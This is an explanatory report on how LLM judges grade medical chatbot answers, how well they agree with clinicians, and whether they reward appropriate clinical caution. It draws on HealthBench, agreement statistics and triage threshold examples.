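# LLM judges of medical answers: clinical caution, local safety norms and calibration by clinicians

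## What does an LLM judge do when it grades a medical answer?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. LLMs power the chatbots that people now ask about symptoms, drugs and test results. An LLM judge is another LLM that a developer prompts to grade the chatbot's answers. Developers and hospitals may consult the grades when choosing a model for clinical use, and a judge can also monitor a chatbot that patients already use.

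Using LLMs to judge medical answers is a recent practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies of it, with 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. OpenAI's models were the judges in 90 of them, most often GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. The worry is that a judge may agree with clinicians on most answers and still make errors that affect safety. It may mark down a chatbot that rightly sends a patient to hospital, pass an answer that leaves out a danger, or mark advice wrong for following a country's own guideline.

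A multiple-choice exam needs no judge, because a simple program can compare the chosen letter with the key. That method fails for free text, where a correct answer may be worded differently from the reference. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, give the example of a question about which vitamin matters for blood clotting. The reference answer is "vitamin K". "Phylloquinone", the chemical name, is also right, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague to count. Longer answers can mix true and false statements. Developers can't rely on multiple-choice tests instead, because patients do not supply four options, and Philipp and colleagues cite a study in which the performance of medical LLMs fell by 39% when the options were removed.

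Clinicians can grade free text, but slowly. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital summaries, over seven minutes per statement. In another study, physicians took about ten minutes to grade one summary of a patient's records, while an LLM judge took 22 seconds. Chatbot answers are usually shorter than patient records, but even at two minutes each, grading 5,000 of them would take a clinician about four working weeks, and the developer needs new grades for every new version.

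### One grading call

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge tested at the Mayo Clinic in the United States on an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Both the assistant and the judge ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each answer, the judge received a single prompt containing the patient's question, the assistant's answer, the patient's operation and passages from the hospital's approved guidance.

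The prompt set out a decision tree. The judge first decided whether the question fell within the assistant's remit. If it did, the judge assessed whether the answer was accurate, complete and safe. If not, the judge checked whether the assistant had declined to answer or redirected the patient. Worked examples and tie-breaking rules covered borderline cases, such as wound problems and questions about medicines. The judge then returned a machine-readable record with fixed fields for the final label, the reasons for it, the supporting guideline passage, the severity of any safety concern and a confidence level.

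Other judges work from a reference answer. Philipp and colleagues gave their judge an exam question, a sample answer and five chatbot answers, and had it label each chatbot answer correct, incorrect or abstain. A chatbot that answered "O" when asked for the universal donor's blood group was wrong, because the answer has to specify O negative. A reference answer shows what one good reply looks like, whereas a rubric (the written criteria, scale and weights for grading) lists the features that earn or lose marks. A judge with neither can rely only on what the model learned in training. The Mayo judge could use that knowledge when no approved passage applied, and it then left the guideline field empty.

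### Scales, comparisons and checklists

Judges return their verdicts in three main formats.

| Format | What the judge receives | What it returns | What a failure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | One text and a quality such as accuracy | A score, often from 1 to 5 | Overstates or understates quality |
| Pairwise comparison | Two texts written for the same case | A preference, sometimes a tie | Picks the wrong model |
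| Yes/no criteria | One text and one or more specific statements about it | "Met" or "not met" for each | Passes harmful content or raises false alarms |

A judge's success in one grading format is poor evidence that it will succeed in another. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six models on German hospital documents. Judges that came close to expert agreement in one format fell short in others. Each format also had its own weakness. In pairwise comparison, the judges reversed their preference on 17% to 34% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts. On a five-point scale, one of the better judges rated the succinctness of report summaries more than a point higher than the experts did.

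Yes/no criteria can be general, such as "does this section contain an error?", or an expert can write a separate list for every case. A case-specific list makes the judge's task easier, because it only has to check one narrow statement at a time. But the expert has to anticipate every danger, because any left off the list won't affect the score.

### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

The best-known checklist of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and according to *TheraAgent* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. A grader model then marks each criterion on that conversation's list as met or not met.

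Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the design. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or mistaken content. The conversations fall into seven themes, among them emergency referral, responding under uncertainty and global health. Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. The score for one answer is:

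score = (points of all criteria met, including negative ones) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

In one of their cases, a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure despite treatment. The list gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 if the answer never directs the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not say to call anyone. It therefore earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12.

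Accounts differ on how a negative score is handled. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper raises each answer's negative score to 0. Heo, Han and colleagues (2026), in the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, average the raw scores first and confine only the average to the range from 0 to 1. The difference matters for safety because only the second procedure lets the haemophilia answer lower the model's average more than an answer that met no criteria would.

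The choice of grader also matters. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 and compared its grades with those given by physicians. Heo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and warn that their scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

The haemophilia list gives heavy weight to calling for help, but a list can also give it little weight. Suppose a 58-year-old smoker writes that she has had pressure in her chest and jaw for twenty minutes. A short answer reads, "Call an ambulance now. Do not wait, and do not drive yourself." A long answer gives a good explanation of her symptoms over several paragraphs, then suggests resting for an hour to see whether the pain passes.

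| Invented criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call emergency services at once | +7 | 7 | 0 |
| Names the likely causes | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Explains how heart pain differs from muscle pain | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Describes the tests a hospital would run | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains how smoking raises her risk | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Suggests questions for her doctor | +3 | 0 | 3 |
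| Advises waiting to see whether the pain passes | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| **Score (out of 30)** | | **7/30 = 0.23** | **15/30 = 0.50** |

The long, dangerous answer scores twice as high as the short one, although the judge has applied every criterion correctly. Even with the two safety criteria set to their limits of +10 and −10, the long answer still leads by 13 points to 10 because the explanatory criteria add up to 23 points. The short answer would score higher only if whoever writes the list cut that total below 20.

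Longer answers also tend to score higher in practice. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, default and detailed replies to the same clinical cases, and both models' scores rose with length. *MDIA* (2026) reports that on HealthBench Professional, a later set of conversations with clinicians, answers under 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out items on the list.

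The judges may not be rewarding length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared answer sheets from two models, one averaging about 230 characters an answer and the other about 520. Six judges gave them nearly equal marks, 0.875 and 0.868. Within a single question, longer answers did score higher, which the paper attributes to their covering more of the criteria. That fits the chest-pain example, where the fault lies in the list.

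To correct for length, OpenAI introduced a score adjustment with HealthBench Professional that subtracts a small amount for each character beyond 2,000 and adds the same amount for each character below. The adjustment can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, Heo and colleagues' medical model KMed-31B led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 41.87 to 38.59 before the adjustment and trailed it by 25.25 to 41.21 afterwards. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700.

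Suppose the two chest-pain answers are 60 and 4,000 characters long. With the length-correction rate that Heo and colleagues applied to HealthBench Hard, the short answer would score higher, 0.39 to 0.34. With the lower rate for HealthBench Professional, it would score lower, 0.29 to 0.44. The correction depends only on length, so it would favour a short dangerous answer just as much.

### Caution and local norms

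Clinical caution, or conservatism, means deferring, referring or escalating under uncertainty because a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. Escalation means directing the user to urgent care or a human professional. If *p* is the probability of an emergency, escalation is worthwhile when *p* × (harm of a miss) exceeds (1 − *p*) × (harm of a false alarm). If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is 1/51, or about 2%. At that threshold, good advice to escalate will prove unnecessary about 98 times in 100.

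*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a chatbot that had to say how urgently a patient needed care when the question left out information the decision depended on. It recommended the emergency room if blood pressure was above 180/120, a same-day clinic if it was between 140 and 180, and otherwise a review within two weeks. The judges had to assign each reply one of four letters, and no single letter fits this one. The researchers later had the judges regrade the replies with "deferred" as a fifth label.

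A medical answer can be too cautious. Collaco and colleagues counted an unnecessary emergency referral as an error, and HealthBench's emergency theme covers needless escalation as well as missed emergencies. Clinicians do not all agree on how much caution is too much. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, they agreed less about safety than about the other qualities they rated. The study suggests that this may be partly because clinicians differ in their risk tolerance and in how much warning or referral they expect.

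A local safety norm is a rule about safe advice that holds in a particular country, health system or community because of its guidelines, laws, drug supply or customs. The Mayo judge applied the norms of one hospital system. When a patient asks about fasting or medicines before an operation, the judge first checks the answer against the hospital's own approved guidance, which is included in the prompt. Without that guidance, it would have to grade against general standards that may differ from the hospital's. Norms can also differ between countries. For example, the haemophilia criterion mentions 911, but a patient in Germany should dial 112.

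The chatbot's caution is separate from the judge's. A cautious chatbot defers, for instance by asking for a blood pressure reading before it gives advice, while a cautious judge abstains, meaning it declines to give a verdict because it lacks a sufficient basis for one. The literature uses "abstention" for both. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, counts "correct abstention" as something the chatbot does and gives the physicians who review its answers a separate "cannot judge" option.

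An LLM judge can be cautious in other respects without being cautious about its own verdicts. Philipp and colleagues told both physicians and LLM judges to abstain if they lacked the expertise to grade an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Two of the strongest judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. Such a judge will also give a definite verdict on a chatbot's deferral, whether or not it has grounds for one.

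### What 95% agreement can hide

Researchers usually test a judge against a clinician reference, meaning the ratings of one clinician or the combined ratings of several. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the reference. Raw agreement is misleading when unsafe answers are rare, as in these invented figures for 1,000 answers.

| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: safe | Total |
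|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Judge: safe** | 40 | 940 | 980 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge and the clinicians agree on 950 of 1,000 answers, or 95%, but the judge passes 40 of the 50 answers that the clinicians rated unsafe. A program that labelled every answer "safe" would also agree with the clinicians on 95% of answers.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

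κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.95, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportion of safe and unsafe labels but assigned them at random. Clinicians label 5% of answers unsafe and the judge labels 2% unsafe, so p_e = (0.05 × 0.02) + (0.95 × 0.98) = 0.932. Kappa is 0.018 ÷ 0.068, or about 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The program that labels every answer "safe" scores 0.

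Kappa can be low simply because one label is rare, so some researchers report other measures beside it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) adds Gwet's AC1 and attributes part of a modest kappa between two clinicians to this effect. Philipp and colleagues add an adjusted kappa equal to 2p_o − 1. For the invented judge, this adjusted kappa is 0.90, which again hides the dangers the judge missed.

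Sensitivity and specificity separate the two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Specificity is the share of safe answers that it doesn't flag, here 940 of 950, or 99%.

Real judges have done much better than the invented one on sensitivity. The Mayo judge flagged 322 of the 357 answers that physicians had classed as incorrect (90.2%) and passed 878 of the 928 correct ones (94.6%). Collaco and colleagues report 94.6% as the sensitivity and 90.2% as the specificity because they treat a correct answer as the positive result. Their "incorrect" category is broader than "unsafe" because it includes answers that were merely incomplete. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* covers only chatbot replies to users at risk of suicide. Clinicians' consensus ratings included 106 of "high potential for harm"; Claude Sonnet 4.5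 matched 82 of them and GPT-5.2 matched 90.

A judge with high sensitivity can also flag many safe answers. Afrasyab's main judge, GPT-5.4 Nano, checked for answers that gave definite advice on insufficient information. It had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55 when measured against three physicians. A judge with those figures would catch all 50 unsafe answers among the 1,000 in the table, but would also flag about 430 safe ones. Clinicians could use the flags to decide what to read first, although only about one in ten would be correct. The flags would greatly overestimate how often the chatbot is unsafe, giving 48% where the clinicians found 5%.

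## How often do LLM judges agree with clinicians, and clinicians with each other?

In several published tests, LLM judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. But clinicians often disagree about medical answers, so a judge can meet that standard and still make many mistakes.

### The case for LLM judges

The largest comparison comes from HealthBench. OpenAI asked physicians whether an answer met a given criterion, then compared their verdicts with those of its grader, GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each made up of one conversation, one answer and one criterion. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

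OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1. F1 is calculated separately for the labels "met" and "not met". It combines P, the share of the grader's uses of a label where the physician chose the same label, with R, the share of the physician's uses where the grader chose the same label.

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. A program that always answered "met" would score 0.87 on that label and 0 on the other, for a macro F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when compared with one another, depending on the theme of the conversation.

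This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 could apply the criteria OpenAI tested, but OpenAI tested only 34, all of them "consensus" criteria that recur across many conversations. It did not test criteria written for a single conversation, such as the dose of clotting factor in the haemophilia case.

A second comparison is smaller but covers whole texts. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of tests of LLMs on medical work. In 13 of the tests, the model writes free text, and a jury of three LLMs rates it for accuracy, completeness and clarity. According to the journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), 20 clinicians rated 56 of the texts on the same criteria. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when raters agree perfectly on which texts are better and near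 0 when their scores are unrelated.

| Texts | Jury with clinicians | Clinicians with each other | Best simpler measure with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 clinical notes | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 25 answers to patients' questions | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Other papers usually quote the bottom row, and the journal version concludes from it that the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other. The evidence for that is thin, with 56 texts and a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury's 0.47. The jury also did worse than clinicians on the notes and better on the patient questions. The last column shows older programs that compare a text with a reference answer by its wording or approximate meaning. On each type of text, one of these programs agreed with the clinicians more than the jury did.

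The ICC also does not show whether the jury was more lenient than the clinicians, because Bedi and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread before calculating it. The ICC would have been the same if the jury had rated every text a full point higher.

Judges have done better on narrower tasks. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of ten LLMs checked whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. The jury's kappa against the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, while a single physician's was 0.67. On summaries from a second system, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 above a single physician's on the same summaries. Collaco and colleagues report that the Mayo Clinic judge agreed with physicians on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.85.

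Both tasks gave the judge something definite to check, either a list of facts or a decision tree with approved guidance. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 49 studies, with agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The studies used different statistics, so the ranges are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large.

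### What changes when a judge replaces the experts

Agreement statistics don't show which decisions would change if a hospital replaced its experts with a judge. Pakull and colleagues tested this on their German hospital documents. For each grading format, they chose one of the judges that had come closest to the experts and compared its decisions with the expert panel's.

On rating scales, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose a different category from the panel in 57.2% of its ratings. In pairwise comparisons, it chose a different winner from the panel in 41.7% of pairs. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B checked patient letters and missed 10% of the errors that oncologists had marked as major or critical.

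Most of gpt-oss-120b's errors on a given criterion went in the same direction, whereas random errors would have raised about as many ratings as they lowered. On summaries of medical reports, it rated accuracy 0.66 points too high on average and thoroughness 0.48 points too low, on a five-point scale. It also favored machine-written text more than the experts did, preferring an LLM's discharge summary to a human's in 33.7% of comparisons, compared with 7.4% for the experts.

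On the patient letters, judges could agree closely with the oncologists and still miss serious errors. Agreement was typically about 0.84 on Gwet's AC1, but the judges caught between 13% and 90% of serious errors. The most sensitive judge, a version of Qwen3-235B that caught 90%, had the lowest agreement, 0.52, because it raised many false alarms.

Pakull and colleagues also report in their audit that, on rating scales, the judges diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. This result depends on the measure. They compared the full spread of the judge's ratings with that of the experts' ratings, and when all experts choose the same score, this method counts any other score heavily. Measured in points, the judges were slightly closer to the experts on the unanimous texts.

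The audit covered summaries, letters and nursing records, so its error rates may not apply to chatbot answers. It also tested only open-weight models, mostly from 2025, because European data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. Stronger commercial models might do better.

### How many studies check the judge at all?

Li, Akhtar and colleagues searched for studies published up to January 2026 and included 49. In 13 of these (27%), no human experts checked the judge. The other 36 studies used a median of three experts, and 21 of those studies used between one and four.

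Even among the 36 studies, not all compared the judge with clinicians answer by answer. In some, the experts wrote reference answers or reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts afterwards. The experts ranged from specialists with decades of experience to graduate students, and six studies did not give the experts' qualifications.

Thirty-six of the 49 studies also did not test the judge for any bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for the answer shown first. Only one looked for unequal treatment of demographic groups. None checked whether the judge's verdicts changed over time, although companies often update their models without notice.

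None of the 49 examined whether the judge received the patient's circumstances or used them properly. The same advice can be right for one patient and dangerous for another. Ibuprofen is reasonable for a healthy adult with back pain, but it can cause serious bleeding in someone who takes warfarin. A judge that sees only the question "What can I take for back pain?" and the answer "Ibuprofen" can't tell the two patients apart. Neither can clinicians who see only the same text, so they and the judge could agree perfectly and all miss the danger.

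The larger review, by Li, Li and colleagues, is more favourable. In the studies that compared a judge with human experts, alignment was often moderate to strong, though it varied widely between tasks. This finding doesn't cover judges that nobody compared with experts. Of the review's 54 studies on clinical decision support, only 5 dealt with clinical safety and quality, while 19 dealt with diagnosis and screening.

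### Clinicians disagree too

A small study of juvenile arthritis shows how hard it can be to establish a clinician standard for checking an LLM judge. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) tested a program built on OpenAI's o3 that suggests treatments. Three paediatric rheumatologists and a GPT-5 judge each rated its advice on ten real cases as 1 (unacceptable), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (excellent).

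| Quality | Rheumatologists' average | GPT-5 judge | Difference | Agreement between rheumatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.3 | 2.5 | +0.2 | 93% |
| Factual consistency | 1.7 | 1.8 | +0.1 | 33% |
| Appropriate treatment | 1.8 | 2.3 | +0.5 | 60% |
| Attention to the patient's wishes | 2.4 | 2.8 | +0.4 | 93% |

The judge was more lenient on average for all four qualities, but ten cases are too few to show that GPT-5 is lenient in general. The last column shows how often pairs of rheumatologists agreed on whether the advice was acceptable. For factual consistency the figure is 33%, the lowest possible with three raters and two verdicts. The rheumatologists therefore split two against one on every case, so no judge could have agreed with all three.

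Barbaric and colleagues also asked each rheumatologist what they would prescribe, and no two gave the same recommendation in more than one of the ten cases. The researchers point out that several treatments can be acceptable for this disease, so the differences need not be mistakes.

Agreement also depends on what raters assess. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app and paired each with three answers, one from a physician and two from LLMs. Six physicians rated the 300 answers, with three rating each one. They rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. The table gives their agreement as a version of kappa for several raters. The sentence column shows a range because the researchers scored the sentence ratings in two ways.

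| Quality | Rating whole answers | Rating single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| The answer is relevant | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| The answer communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

A physician can often check a fact from one sentence, but needs the whole answer to judge whether it addresses the question. Risks are hard to rate from either a single sentence or the whole answer, probably because the rater has to notice what is missing. Bologna and colleagues gave a GPT-4o judge the same instructions as the physicians. On correctness and relevance, it agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. The researchers do not claim this for risks, where agreement among the physicians was too low to provide a good standard for comparison.

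Clinicians still disagree when they use a detailed rubric. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* introduces a grading tool for clinicians that covers ten qualities, including accuracy, safety and recognition of uncertainty. Yesil (2026), in *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI*, reports that 15 clinicians used it to grade 250 items, including images and videos. Pairs of clinicians gave the same score on a four-point scale 31% to 53% of the time. When the researchers merged the scores into broader categories, agreement rose to between 59% and 80%.

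Reviewers also disagreed in *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, where two reviewers reached consensus on 60.6% of evaluations and a third settled the rest. They found it particularly hard to agree on what counted as potential harm. Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from a scoping review that human evaluation of health LLMs is not standardised enough, and call for common definitions and guidance for raters.

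### Why do physicians disagree about HealthBench answers?

Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that physicians disagree because some are strict and others lenient. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random. Leaving out the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

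Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty.

Clinical caution also matters most in those conversations. If a user mentions a headache but not her blood pressure, one physician may want the chatbot to ask for it and another may accept general advice. Physicians disagreed most on criteria about seeking context (30.0%), followed by emergency referral (25.8%). A judge's overall agreement score therefore includes many verdicts on caution for which the physicians' reference labels are least reliable.

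Test designers could reduce the disagreement by adding the missing facts to a conversation, but then they would no longer be testing whether the chatbot asks for them. The reduction also wouldn't be large, since the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest may arise because individual physicians grade inconsistently, but we can't tell from the data because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-read borderline samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

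### Could the judge be right?

If clinicians are this inconsistent, a judge that differs from them may be correct. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4o judge that found mistakes human reviewers had missed, such as a list of asthma medicines that included drugs for other conditions.

When a judge and clinicians disagree, a guideline or a drug's official label can settle the dispute if it answers the question directly, is up to date and applies to the patient and the country. If the label shows that the judge is right about the licensed maximum dose, for example, the researchers should correct the clinician reference, however many clinicians disagreed. But a judge that can't look up these documents may apply an old guideline or another country's. Li, Li and colleagues found that only 6 of their 134 studies had the judge consult retrieved evidence such as guidelines or patient records.

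Other disagreements are about how serious a fault is. The GPT-5 judge in the arthritis study gave four cases the lowest score for safety, factual consistency or both. The reasons it gave were that the advice left out dosing and monitoring details or only partly followed the guidelines, for example by not stepping up treatment after a standard drug had failed. In two of the four cases, the rheumatologists made the same criticism but gave a higher score.

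A guideline can show that the advice departed from it, but not always whether the departure was wrong for a particular child. Barbaric and colleagues note that the guideline evidence for this disease is limited and often conditional. The rheumatologists also drew on their own experience and newer research. Here the judge was stricter about guidelines than the specialists, although it gave higher scores on average.

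Guidelines may also leave open how cautious to be. Two clinicians can agree that a patient has a 2% chance of an emergency but disagree about sending her to hospital, because one thinks a missed emergency is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 20 times as harmful. By the earlier escalation formula, the first clinician's threshold is about 1% and the second's is about 5%. If an LLM judge agrees with one of them, that doesn't show the other is wrong. A health service has to choose the threshold and write it into the rubric.

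Agreement between the judge and several other LLMs does not settle a dispute either. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data can have the same gaps, so a judge may accept a chatbot's error because it would make the same error itself. In the arthritis study, both the judge and the model it graded came from OpenAI.

### Matching clinicians still leaves room for error

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that disagreement among physicians best explains GPT-4.1's score of 0.71, because it limits how high any grader can score. It does limit scores, but the limit is higher than the level of agreement among physicians.

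HealthBench's disagreement rate implies that two physicians grading 1,000 cases would agree on 775 of them. On the other 225, any verdict matches one physician and contradicts the other. A judge that gave the physicians' verdict whenever they agreed would match a randomly chosen physician on those 775 cases plus half of the 225, or about 89% of the total.

Now suppose a judge matches a randomly chosen physician on 77.5% of cases, exactly as often as the physicians match each other. It gets the same 112 or so matches from the split cases, so its other 662 or so must come from the 775 cases on which the physicians agreed. It therefore contradicts both physicians on about 112 of those cases. Its developer could truthfully report "physician-level agreement" even if many of the 112 were missed emergencies. Two physicians can make the same mistake, so the judge may be right about some of these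 cases, but the only way to find out is to review them.

Systematic errors are a further problem because averaging over more answers doesn't reduce them. Suppose clinicians' ratings vary randomly around a fair score with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Their average will typically be off by 0.19 points over 10 answers and by 0.02 over 1,000. If a judge scores answers half a point too high, its average will still be half a point too high after 1,000 answers.

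Such a constant error would leave the ranking of two chatbots unchanged, but it could change whether a chatbot passes a fixed standard. The rheumatologists gave the arthritis program an average of 1.8 for appropriate treatment, just below "acceptable", while the judge gave it 2.3. A hospital that required an average of at least 2 would have rejected the program based on the rheumatologists' ratings but approved it based on the judge's.

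## Do LLM judges recognise appropriate caution?

Most evidence on this question is indirect. Researchers have measured how models weigh missed dangers against false alarms, how judges react to hedged answers and how often judges decline to give a verdict, but they have rarely tested whether a judge can tell a necessary referral from a needless one.

### When is it right to refer a patient?

Rearranged, the earlier escalation formula makes referral the better advice when the probability of danger, *p*, passes a threshold set by the cost of a false alarm, C_f, and the cost of a missed danger, C_m:

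*p* > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, referral is justified once the chance of an emergency exceeds about 2%. A judge that weights the two errors equally sets this threshold at 50%, so it will rate a correct referral as excessive when a patient has a 10% chance of an emergency.

The threshold also depends on where the patient lives. If the nearest hospital is a day's journey away, and lost wages and fares make a false alarm three times as harmful, the threshold rises to 3/53, or about 5.7%. The table shows the total harm from each kind of advice for 1,000 patients, counting correct advice as 0, a false alarm near a hospital as 1, a false alarm far from one as 3 and a missed emergency as 50.

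| Chance of an emergency | Refer everyone, hospital nearby | Refer everyone, hospital far away | Keep everyone at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 995 | 2,985 | **250** |
| 4% | **960** | 2,880 | 2,000 |
| 10% | **900** | 2,700 | 5,000 |

At 4%, referral is right for patients near a hospital but not for those far away. At 0.5%, it is wrong for both groups. The judge that weighs both errors equally would rate advice to stay home above referral in all three rows. In the last row, that advice does more than five times as much harm as referral to a nearby hospital.

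The right ratio can differ between health services as well as between clinicians. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, use the same formula and note that a crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic may reasonably choose different ratios. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, builds this choice into its scoring. One scheme gives a 50-point penalty for treating an emergency on the spot instead of referring it. Another, meant for regions where the larger hospitals are nearly full, gives an 8-point penalty for referring a patient whom the local clinic could have treated.

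Clinicians seem to lean towards caution in practice. In *Dental-TriageBench* (2026), dentists made slightly more unnecessary referrals than the AI models but missed far fewer necessary ones.

### What ratio do language models use?

A model behaves as if it had a ratio for weighing missed emergencies against false alarms, even when nobody has given it one. Yamin and colleagues inferred this ratio by asking models about each patient in two separate queries, one for the probability of an emergency and one for a triage decision. For example, a model that refers patients whenever its own estimate exceeds 1 in 11 acts as though a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

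The cases came from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

A lack of medical knowledge did not explain most of the gap. All the models could rank patients by risk, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. They gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability of being one than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as serious as a false alarm, it caught about 50% more emergencies without sending more non-emergency patients to hospital.

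These figures rest on few cases, because the 64 emergencies work out to only four patients, each repeated with details such as race and sex changed. On a larger set that included less clear-cut emergencies, the models ranked patients correctly 88% to 94% of the time.

When the prompt stated no ratio, the models' decisions favoured safety, some moderately and some strongly. A judge built on one of these models might do the same, but Yamin and colleagues tested them as triage advisers, and a model may apply a different ratio when it grades someone else's advice. Stating a ratio in the prompt may not be enough to make a judge apply it. GPT-5.4 followed a stated ratio closely, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved towards it without going far enough, and GPT-5-mini barely moved with its reasoning switched off.

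*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* provides the clearest evidence on the direction of judges' errors. The study made 1,350 comparisons between GPT-4o's verdicts on chatbot replies and individual clinicians' ratings. GPT-4o missed a high potential for harm 61 times and reported one that the clinician had not seen 53 times, so it was about as cautious as the clinicians. But if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the 61 misses outweigh the 53 false alarms by more than 50 to 1. A health service might therefore want a judge that is more cautious than its average clinician.

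### Do judges mark down expressions of doubt?

An answer can be cautious in its wording as well as its advice, and LLM judges have tended to mark down cautious wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges on answers with phrases signalling confidence or doubt. These phrases influenced all the judges, including GPT-4o, which penalised doubt more than confidence, as did the others. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) calls the preference for confident answers over hedged ones "assertiveness bias" and includes it in a set of tests for judges.

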